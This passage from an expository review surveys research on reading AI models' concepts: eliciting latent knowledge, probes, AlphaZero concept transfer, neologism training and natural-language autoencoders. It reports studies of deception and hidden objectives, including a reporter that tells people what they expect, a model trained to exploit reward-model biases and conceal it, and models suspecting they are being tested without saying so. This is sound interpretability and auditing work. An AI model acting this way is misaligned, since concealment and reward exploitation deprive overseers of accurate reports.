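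His method translates states instead. A map φ turns each state of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one, and the value of a new state is the average of the old values, weighted by these probabilities. To find φ, he also uses a map ψ in the other direction. For each action x, let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the tables of probabilities with which x leads from one state to another in the old and new models. The maps should make

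ψ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ ψ ≈ T₀ˣ

The first formula, read from right to left, translates a state in the new model into the old model, predicts the action's effect there, and translates the result back. The outcome should match the new model's direct prediction. The second formula requires the same in reverse, and both models should also predict similar sensor readings. A program starts with random maps and improves them in small steps.

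De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best maps from ten runs gave these results:

| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value under the goal | Chance of returning to itself after a round trip |
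|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 1.000 |

The translated goal is to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand in the left half of the corridor, the result for the middle cell would be unclear, with a value of 0.503. Even this slight lean to the left is an accident of the search, because the corridor is symmetrical and the mirror-image solution, which leans to the right, scores equally well.

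The simulation is also poor for the middle cell. An agent that moves right from the middle reaches cell 4. In the old model, however, the middle cell becomes an even mixture of cells 2 and 3, and both move one step right. Translating the result back gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end a probability of 0.50. De Blanc writes that the round trip nearly recovers the initial information, which is true of the ends but not of the middle.

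"At the right end" and "three steps from the left end" describe the same cell in the old corridor but different cells in the new one. The method picks the right end because the agent's sensors can recognise it. Neither model records why the programmer chose the original cell. If the reason was that a charger stood three steps from the left end, the translated goal sends the agent to the wrong place.

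### A diamond that looks safe

De Blanc's programmer could inspect both models, but a neural network has no readable list of states. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, poses the problem for this case. In its example, a machine guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and motors. A network called the *predictor* takes a plan for the motors and predicts what the camera will show, and the machine carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans may let a thief replace the diamond with a fake and still produce a good video. The predictor probably has to represent the swap somewhere to predict that video correctly, and the problem is to get this information out.

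The proposal is to train a second component, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" There are two ways in which it could come to answer:

- The *direct translator* finds what in the predictor's model corresponds to the human concept. For example, the predictor may record what is at each point in space. The translator then looks for the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault.
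- The *human simulator* takes only the plan and the predicted video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

People can provide training labels only for cases they understand. On those cases, the two reporters agree:

| What happens | Could people label it? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
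| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief puts up a screen showing the diamond, then takes it | No | "No" | "Yes" |

Both reporters have zero training error, so training does not favour the translator. If people mislabel even one example, the simulator fits the training data better because it reproduces their mistake. More careful labelling lets people judge more cases, but a simulator of more careful people would still fit all of them.

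In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a formal version of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can't observe whether the sun was shining, so they can't directly reward correct answers about it. A system is *honest* if it reports its own best estimate. They showed that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training might still produce an honest system most of the time, and the theorem doesn't cover strategies that look at how a system arrives at its answers.

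### Two ways to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues examined remedies of that kind, which penalise the simulator for how it works rather than for its answers. One remedy penalises complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's terms to human ones. If the model of people takes 10,000 lines of code and the dictionary takes 500, a penalty on length selects the translator.

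A larger predictor provides a counterexample. The model of people stays at 10,000 lines however large the predictor gets, but the dictionary may grow. If the predictor describes a room in terms of fields rather than solid objects, the dictionary may need 50,000 lines to specify which patterns of fields amount to a diamond in a vault, and the same penalty then selects the simulator. Asking for a reporter that answers only one question shortens the dictionary, but it could still grow without limit.

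The other remedy came from a competition in early 2022, which received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. One winning proposal was to require the reporter's answers to change gradually. Suppose that in a series of thefts the screen goes up in 1 second, then ½, then ¼, and so on. By the tenth theft, the movement takes about 0.002 seconds and falls between two frames of the video. The translator answers "no" every time, but the simulator switches from "no" to "yes" at the tenth theft, although it hardly differs from the ninth. A penalty for large changes in the answer between similar activations would therefore count against the simulator.

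But similar activations can represent different situations. If a predictor stores facts as something like sentences, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" differ by one word. The translator has to change its answer abruptly between them, so it is penalized instead. Training by itself also doesn't determine which activations count as close, as the stretched word vectors showed.

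Both counterexamples describe predictors that could exist but that nobody has found. Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy if they can think of one case that defeats it, because they want a method that still works for systems far more capable than people. That is a reasonable standard for a guarantee, but a remedy that fails it may still work on every network built so far.

### Probes trained on easy questions

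Experiments can show which kind of reporter tends to result from training. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes on the models' activations. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would fit the truthful prompts perfectly and fail on the prompts containing "Bob", much as the human simulator fails on the hidden theft.

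Most probes on the middle layers did not fail in this way. The researchers scored the models' own answers by how well they ranked true statements above false ones, then compared the scores with and without Bob in the prompt. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the difference, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those in its training data. For example, if the models scored 0.95 on truthful prompts and 0.55 on Bob's, a probe that recovered 75% of the difference would score 0.85.

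*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of adapting a language model, including classifiers trained on its activations. Training on easy questions often improved performance on hard questions about as much as training on hard ones did, and this held for several measures of difficulty.

These results make the direct translator look more plausible than the worst-case argument suggests. But the researchers knew the answers to all their hard questions, and the questions used ordinary human concepts. A model that has learned from human text may well represent whether a sum is correct in a form that a simple probe can read, but it might not have an equally simple representation of a kind of sensor tampering that no person has thought of. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps failed on sentences with new names,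 so even a small change in the inputs can make a flexible method of reading activations fail.

The Alignment Research Center later proposed a method that doesn't require translating "the diamond is in the vault". *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests identifying the normal reason the diamond appears on camera, then checking whether it appears for the same reason in a new case. Mallen and colleagues tried a detector of this type, which ranked untruthful answers as more anomalous than truthful ones about 95% of the time. However, such a detector shows only that something is unusual. Either a thief or a new lighting system could trigger it, and people would need another way to tell which it was.

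### Where information about values would come from

Suppose someone did find an automatic method that learns from easy cases and comes with a guarantee. There is an argument that such a method would be too good to be true. It assumes that the method meets two conditions:

- *Safety.* The reporter never says "yes" when the right answer is "no". It may say "no" when the right answer is "yes".
- *Generalisation.* The reporter correctly says "yes" in at least one case outside the set that people could label.

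The argument then goes as follows:

1. Train a reporter on the cases people can label. By the second condition, it says "yes" in some new case, and by the first, it is right.
2. Add the new case to the training data and repeat. As long as there are suitable predictors to work with, each round adds at least one case.
3. The process can stop only when it has covered every case, including those so unfamiliar that people would have to decide how to extend their concept.
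4. How people should extend a concept depends on what they want it for, and so on their values.
5. The original data contained only answers to factual questions, such as whether a diamond was in a vault. So where did the information about values come from?

If a surgical robot replaced a dog with its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would look normal, but the dog would starve because its body could not use food made of ordinary molecules. People who knew this would not call the dog healthy. Yet a mirror-image diamond is as good as the original, and moving or rotating a dog does it no harm. To know that "diamond" still applies after mirroring but "healthy" does not, a system apparently has to know what people value in diamonds and in dogs.

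One reply is that the reporter need not answer every question. If a plan would grind the diamond to dust, it can classify the case as ambiguous, and the machine can choose another plan. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to clear cases, in which a concrete question has an unmistakable answer that the system knows. The theft of a diamond hidden by a fake screen is a clear case, even though nobody watching could label it correctly. The process might therefore stop once it has covered the clear cases.

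Defenders of the argument answer that knowing when to stop also requires knowledge of people's values. Someone who has never heard of mirror-image molecules would not think to mark the mirrored dog as a doubtful case. A very cautious system could refuse everything outside its experience, but it would also refuse many harmless plans, and it would still need some measure of what counts as outside.

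Another reply is that the information comes in through the assumptions. Step 2 assumes that for every set of labelled cases, someone can find a predictor whose activations contain a simple and safe rule for extending the concept beyond those cases. If the concept depends on human values in some of the labelled cases, this assumes that some predictor has already learned those values. It could have learned them from videos or text about people, which contain plenty of information about what people want. The labels would then only have to pick out the right part of what the predictor had learned.

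The repetition can also fail. If there are infinitely many cases, each round may add less than the one before. Coverage that starts at 10% of the cases and grows by 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on never exceeds 30%. And if each round independently has a 99% chance of being free of errors, the chance that a hundred rounds are all free of errors is only about 37%.

The argument lacks a formal proof of impossibility and does not show that a reporter trained on easy cases must miss a hidden theft. It is more convincing about concepts such as "healthy", where people may not have decided what to say. In de Blanc's corridor, too, the missing information was the programmer's reason for choosing a cell. A method can get such information by asking people or modelling them, but not from a list of correctly labelled cells.

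### How alien a machine's concepts could be

The difficulty of translation depends on how much a machine's concepts would differ from human ones. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about advanced AI, to this question. Yudkowsky had written that an AI's thoughts do not consist of the concepts people use. Wentworth thinks most human concepts are natural enough to have fairly short translations into a capable system's terms, and hopes natural latents will help find them. He gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of perhaps 10–20%.

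Wentworth also describes what would follow if Yudkowsky were right. Instructions would fail because the system could not represent what people meant by them. A system with the goal of keeping "humans" around might replace them with something that met its own version of the concept and used fewer resources. Interpretability research would find rough correlations that broke down in new situations. In the less extreme version, which he takes more seriously, translations exist but are very long, so giving a machine the right one would take great precision.

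Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is more moderate than this. He would not be surprised if an AI had a distinct concept of electrons, and he expects its ontology to match the human one to some extent where it serves only to predict the natural world. He expects less agreement on concepts about possible actions, and least on *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker's own mind works. His example is "easy to understand", which depends on the mind that has to do the understanding. A machine without anything like effort may have no such concept. He considers both human values and *corrigibility* (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

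Another commenter objects that a machine can learn reflective concepts from outside. Anything that predicts people well has to predict what they find easy, appealing or wrong, so it probably represents these things explicitly. Similarly, someone who predicts students' mistakes in mathematics benefits from knowing the right answers. A related objection is that a machine that shared no concepts with humans couldn't learn from their books, and would have to rebuild science from scratch. This counts against the extreme view, but not against Yudkowsky's reply, in which he allows for shared concepts in physics.

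The objection about prediction seems right within limits, and it is especially plausible for language models, which learn from human writing. But a machine that can predict which plans people will call easy to understand may, like the human simulator, have learned only what people would say. Reporting what people would say is plainly wrong for "the diamond is in the vault". It is nearly right for "appealing", since what people find appealing depends on their reactions. "Easy to understand" lies in between, because people can believe they have understood a plan when they have not.

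Wentworth and Yudkowsky agree that having a concept is not the same as acting on it. Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods can reliably give a machine any goal its builders intend, even if a short translation of that goal exists. He guesses that more of the disagreement is about this. Wentworth answers that he doesn't expect such training to work either, and that his hopes mostly rest on other methods.

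## Machine concepts that have no human name

Some machines already do better than people at tasks such as chess, so they are a natural place to look for concepts that people lack. A *machine-native concept* is a regularity that a machine uses and for which people have no ready concept. When a pattern in a network has no name, there are three possibilities:

- *People have the concept but no word for it.* Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the Dutch "gezelligheid", the warmth and cosiness of good company. English has no single word for it, but English speakers know the feeling.
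- *People could learn it.* The concept lies in what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help.
- *People could not hold it in mind at all.* A rule with a thousand conditions might be like this.

Only the last two are machine-native. People already had a concept of the V shape that Cammarata saw in the neuron for cats and cars, and a word for it, but had overlooked it.

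Sorting tests can help show whether people already have a machine's concept, can learn it, or cannot. Suppose a machine divides pictures into two groups, and researchers show people a few sorted pictures and ask them to sort ten new ones. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so people who succeed at once probably had the concept already. If people fail at first but succeed on new pictures after long practice, while others without practice still fail, those who practised have learned the concept. Continued failure is harder to interpret, because the teaching may have been poor. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will never be able to reason about some machine behaviour, but their example, a meaningless word in a prompt that completely changes the response, shows only that nobody has explained the effect yet.

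### Searching AlphaZero for new chess concepts

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself without seeing any human games, has some concepts that resemble human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) identified concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of another chess network, but with only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. As with the Othello probes, however, the deeper layers may hold something close to the human concept in a form that the probe missed.

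Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that only the machine had, and then tried to teach them to people. They assumed that a concept is a direction in AlphaZero's activations and that it gives the program a reason to prefer one plan to another. Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it preferred with weaker lines and looked for the vector v with the smallest total size that satisfies

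v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activation in the preferred line and z⁻ the activation in the weaker one. A vector of zeros satisfies this trivially, so suppose the difference must be at least 1. Here are two steps with invented activations:

| | Preferred line | Weaker line |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (3, 3, 1) | (1, 3, 2) |
| Step 2 | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 2) |

The vector (½, 0, 0) gives the preferred line a score of 1.5 and the other line 0.5 at the first step, then 2 and 1 at the second. The vector (0, −1, −1) also separates the lines by 1 at each step, but the absolute values of its entries add up to 2, compared with ½ for the first vector, so the method chooses the first. Preferring small vectors is meant to leave out irrelevant information. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that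 AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them may have been arbitrary.

The candidates then had to pass two filters:

1. *Novelty.* The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and kept vectors containing information found only in AlphaZero's games. For instance, if activations from human games always had a third number of 0, no combination of them could produce the vector (0, 0, 1).
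2. *Teachability.* An AI student without the concept studied positions that illustrate it. The researchers kept the concept if this helped the student improve at such positions.

To choose which layers to search, the researchers used 17,184 positions to count the independent directions that each set of games covers. AlphaZero's games covered more directions than the grandmasters' in two late layers but not at the input, so the extra directions didn't simply come from more varied positions. However, the novelty filter compares only games, so it would count a plan as new if grandmasters understood it but had never reached a position that calls for it.

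### Four grandmasters

In one example, Black's king is exposed and White's queen and rooks are ready to attack it. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, but warn that any label oversimplifies it.

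The researchers therefore taught the concepts through examples. Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then solved further positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the lessons. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

Schut and colleagues call this a preliminary study and a proof of concept. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve in 1 case out of 16. There was also no control group to measure how much practice alone would have helped. The players may also have learned something more general, such as that AlphaZero often plays a quiet move instead of an obvious attack. Giving other grandmasters lessons on AlphaZero's moves in unrelated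 positions would help rule this out.

The study provides some evidence that AlphaZero has concepts people lack but can learn. It does not provide evidence about concepts beyond human understanding, because the teachability filter was meant to remove any concept another player could not learn. The concepts that remained may not be entirely new. According to Schut and colleagues, they often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break with traditional principles, and the difference may lie in which ideas AlphaZero treats as relevant to a position.

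### The case for new words

The grandmasters learned from positions without having a name for what they learned. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that understanding AI in general will require new words, or *neologisms*:

1. People and machines have different concepts. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played a 37th move in a 2016 game of Go against Lee Sedol that surprised top players, and the idea behind it is still not fully understood.
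2. Existing words therefore don't fit machine concepts exactly. If researchers call a neuron a "sentiment neuron", they will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. Nor does a machine necessarily understand a human word as people do.
3. People need to refer to these concepts briefly and combine them with others, as "house" combines with other words in "houseboat" and "courthouse".
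4. So people and machines need new words for them.

A useful word must also be neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little information. Hewitt and colleagues think explanations that trace every step of a network's computation are too specific, and tests of only its outputs are too general.

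One objection to the first premise is that the difference will disappear as models improve, since they have already become much better at human tasks. Hewitt and colleagues reply that these improvements came while machines were catching up with people, and that machines that surpass people will have more concepts that people lack. AlphaZero makes this plausible for chess. But the premise need not hold equally in every domain, and models that learn from human text may share more concepts with people than AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself.

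### Adding a word to a frozen model

A language model turns each word or word fragment into a vector, its *embedding*, before doing anything else. To teach a model a new word, researchers add one embedding and train only that:

1. They give the new word the embedding of a neutral existing word, such as "general".
2. They add a request such as "Give me a ~short answer" to many ordinary questions, where "~short" is the new word.
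3. They pair each question with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
4. They adjust the new embedding so that the model favours the first kind of response, while all its other numbers stay frozen.

A common choice for the error to reduce is

L = −ln σ(β(c − r)) − ln σ(βc)

where c and r are the increases in the logarithm of the probability of the chosen and rejected responses since training began, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), and β is a constant, here 0.2. At the start c and r are 0, so L is 1.39. If the chosen response becomes about 150 times as likely (c = 5) and the rejected one stays the same, L falls to 0.63. If instead the rejected response becomes 150 times less likely and the chosen one stays the same, L falls only to 1.01. The second term therefore rewards making good responses likely rather than merely suppressing bad ones.

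For Mistral 7B, a new word has 4,096 numbers to train. When nobody uses the word, the model behaves exactly as before.

In their first experiments, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for variety. They asked a Gemma model to guess a randomly chosen number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number within 100 guesses, whereas random guessing would have a 69% chance within 10. The new word made the model's guesses much more varied.

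The researchers intended another new word to convey one of the machine's concepts to people. Gemma rated several of its own responses to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. They then asked for "extremely good" and "extremely not good" responses, with the new word in place of "good". Gemma rated the first kind 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2. The second request also often led to refusals, although the training had never included "not". People can learn from this that Gemma rates refusals low, which is informative but easy to express in existing words.

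### The model's definitions of its new words

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts in Gemma 3 4B, then asked the model to define them by giving synonyms and answering a twelve-question questionnaire. A stronger model summarised the questionnaire answers in a longer description. To test a definition, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured how far it moved Gemma from its normal behaviour towards the training examples. For example, Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences, while the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. Replacing the new word with "lack", as in "a lack answer", reduced Gemma's average to 15.8 sentences, closing 65% of the gap (27.1/41.7).

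| Concept | New word | Model's long description | Best synonym tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked surprisingly well, given that the training had included no definitions. But a definition can close the gap without having the right meaning. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, or to refuse to engage. Such replies are wrong, but so is a fluent answer with a false date, and a score for wrongness can't distinguish the two.

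Some of the synonyms seem to reflect the embedding each new word started from. The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short text started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". "Lack" also shortened the answers of a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. Both models come from Google, so it would be useful to know whether "lack" has the same effect on unrelated models.

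A model can also invent words. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* trained the word "~kidmode" for answers that suit schoolchildren, and Mistral 7B described such answers as "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". The model explained "poornessily" as making things simple and easy to understand, so it looks like a new word for an old concept. The researchers suspect that the invented words were just failed attempts to write "~kidmode".

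### A concept or a bundle

A new word comes to stand for whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, which may be several things at once. The clearest test is a word for "likely", meaning that a stronger Gemini model finds the response more probable than a reference response by a set margin. This is the closest the follow-up came to a machine-native concept, since people have no feel for which answers Gemini finds probable. Hewitt and colleagues trained it together with words for "short" and "numerical" (containing more digits):

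| Words in the request | Responses that were short | Responses that were likely |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 74% | 72% |
| Likely | 63% | 67% |
| Short, likely | 66% | 74% |
| Numerical | 5% | 10% |
| Numerical, likely | 4% | 24% |

The word for "short" has many of the same effects as the word for "likely", and even produces slightly more likely responses when used alone. But adding "likely" to "numerical" more than doubles the share of likely responses without making them shorter, so the word for "likely" also conveys something besides brevity. Combining words in this way can show that a word has several meanings, but not what all of them are.

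Defenders of new words can reply that many human words are bundles too, as Wittgenstein argued about "game". A bundle is still useful if its parts keep occurring together in new situations. Otherwise, people need more than one word. The method is also weakest when words are combined. In the Mistral experiment, "~kidmode" closed 69% of the gap alone but only 23% together with "~short".

### Using a word and understanding it

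A person can type a new word into a prompt and get the desired answers without knowing what the word means. The model may likewise respond correctly to requests that resemble its training without connecting the word to anything else. Hewitt and colleagues answer that a word succeeds if it lets people communicate something useful, which can be tested. If concepts are abilities, understanding a word may be little more than using it correctly in enough different ways.

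The range of ways a model can use a new word matters. Mistral's answers became more technical as the request changed from "~kidmode" to "not ~kidmode" to "anti-~kidmode", so the model had learned more than a response to one fixed phrase. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) widens the range by training a word on questions about a trait as well as on requests. It also trains both the embedding the model uses to read the word and the numbers that determine when the model writes it.

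People still have to learn the concept themselves. The grandmasters had to study positions, and someone who wanted to understand "likely" would probably have to study responses. So far, the chess study has taught people concepts without using new words. The language experiments have taught models new words, but they haven't tested whether people learned anything from those words. Supporting the argument for a shared vocabulary would take an experiment that teaches a model a new word and also teaches people the concept it names.

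### Whether old words would do

Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words if the description is long enough, but they think such descriptions would be too cumbersome. Conversation would be very slow if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one.

The results support the objection more than the overall averages suggest. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap and the long descriptions closed 83%, but this difference comes entirely from one concept, the frequent use of "like". For the other six concepts, the new words averaged 90% and the descriptions 92%. The model described the exception poorly, but the English instruction "use the word 'like' often" describes it perfectly well. In the Mistral experiment, ordinary instructions did about as well as the new word for short answers (95% against 96%) and better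 for answers suited to children (86% against 69%).

These comparisons favour old words because the researchers had already defined nearly all the concepts in English. "Likely" is a better test. Its definition is one English sentence, but knowing it doesn't tell anyone how to write such a response. The new word produced likely responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. The next step would be to study the successful responses and try to write instructions that work as well. If nobody could, "likely" would be a concept that people can define and a machine can use, but that people cannot yet teach with existing words.

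## Turning activations into sentences

Existing words can also describe a whole activation rather than a single concept. Several research groups have trained language models to write such descriptions, so people can read a paragraph instead of looking up directions or dictionary entries one at a time. Showing that the paragraph is true is much harder than generating it.

### From numbers to words and back

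Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper from Anthropic, work with three copies of one language model: a target, a describer and a rebuilder. A round of training goes like this:

1. The target reads a text, and the researchers copy its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
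2. The describer receives a fixed request to explain an activation, with the activation itself in place of one token of the request. It writes several descriptions, each under 500 tokens long.
3. The rebuilder reads a description, without seeing the activation or the text, and produces a list of numbers.
4. The training program measures the squared distance between this list and the activation. It makes descriptions that gave a close match more likely in future, and adjusts the rebuilder to reduce the distance.

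The score for a set of activations is

1 − (average squared distance from the rebuilt activation) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and a perfect rebuild scores 1.

The score does not depend on whether the text is readable, and in some early runs the describer's text became garbled while the score rose. The researchers therefore first train the describer and rebuilder on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads passages and writes down what a language model might be "thinking about" at the point where each one stops. This stage alone gives a score of 0.3–0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6–0.8. The system therefore reaches about half its final score when the describer has only learned to imitate Claude's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses introduce biases they have not studied.

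The descriptions have provided useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This made the researchers suspect the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English paired with answers still in the original language.

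### Asking questions about an activation

An older approach trains a model to answer questions about activations. In LatentQA (2024), the activations come from conversations that contain an instruction, such as to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics. Because the researchers know the instruction, they know the right answer to a question about what the assistant is doing, and they train the model to give that answer from the activations. Later researchers called such models *activation oracles* and found that they answer better if they have also been trained to recover text from activations.

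An oracle learns only from questions whose answers researchers can establish, and it may do badly on other kinds of question. It also misses whatever nobody thinks to ask about, and few people would have asked whether the model represented an English-speaking user as Russian. A describer needs no known answers, because its description can be checked by rebuilding the activation from it, but it can leave out anything that contributes little to rebuilding the activation.

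The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their describers into oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by 10%. When they asked one oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently explained how memorable a brand name was. Oracles that started from a describer did better than those that started from the unmodified model. But training the model to reproduce the words just before the activation took less compute and often prepared it about as well.

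### Private codes

A description can be false even when the activation is rebuilt closely from it. Suppose the describer writes "dog" for activations about cats and "cat" for activations about dogs, and the rebuilder has learned to reverse the swap. The score would be perfect even though every description is wrong. The round trip can't expose this because the two models train together. They could also hide information in their word choice, for example by using "feline" for kittens and "cat" for adult cats, or in the order of the sentences.

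The researchers looked for such codes by altering the descriptions before the rebuilder read them. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting them to two or three sentences or removing contradictory claims lowered it much more, but these changes also remove information, so the larger drop isn't evidence of a code.

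These results are good evidence against a code in the wording or the order. They can't rule out the swap of cats and dogs, because the French "chien" would be just as false as "dog". Editing a description is a better test for such a swap. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. With a strong enough change, the model's line usually ended in "mouse" or "house", although only about half of the attempts worked well. We would have no reason to expect this if "rabbit" and "mouse" had private meanings.

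The edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, since the new description contained it. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, even though the edit added no numbers. Random changes to the activation had less effect. But the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

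### Invented details

A description can also contain plausible details that are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the describer named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage didn't mention. False claims about the text were common, and training did not make them rarer. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

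If the rebuilder ignores a detail, deleting it should not change the rebuild. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time. On average, removing a true claim worsened the rebuild most, followed by a false claim related to the text, then an unrelated false claim. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

The result for related false claims suggests why invented claims persist. Naming the wrong chronicle can improve the score because it still gives the rebuilder the correct topic, Korean court history. A true claim can also look unimportant in a deletion test if another sentence repeats it.

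These checks cover only claims about the text, which can be compared with the text itself. A claim that the model suspects a test can't be checked this way, so the researchers changed things that should affect the suspicion. They compared tests with ordinary use, rewrote test questions to look more natural, and steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. Mentions of a test in the descriptions generally rose and fell as expected. On 10 of 16 evaluations, such mentions appeared in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced the suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions they appeared in 2 of 50, both about designing evaluations. This supports comparisons between conditions, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model is 20% sure that it is being tested.

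### A planted objective

Researchers can also plant a fact in a model and see whether the descriptions reveal it. An earlier Anthropic team trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of *reward models*, the programs that score answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

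Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a describer for this model on ordinary text without the Oxford documents, then gave it to an AI agent that was auditing the model. The agent could identify the hidden objective without access to the training data. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions that attributed the chocolate to known biases of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same text did not reliably help. It had entries for individual biases, such as chocolate, but none for the idea that connects them.

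However, the describer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the Oxford study. It might have detected the chocolate in the activation and filled in the rest from its weights. Describers for a later layer started with the same information but mentioned particular biases and not reward models, which counts against this explanation, and earlier work had also failed to find the concept in later layers. A describer that started from an unaltered Haiku would be a more direct test. The discovery is valuable to an auditor either way, but if it came from the describer's weights, the description is not a translation of the activation.

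A description can also be true and leave out what matters most. Each fact affects the score in proportion to how much of the activation's variation it accounts for. If a text's topic accounts for 60% of the variation and the model's suspicion that it is being tested accounts for 1%, omitting the suspicion lowers the score by only 0.01.

### The words a model is ready to say

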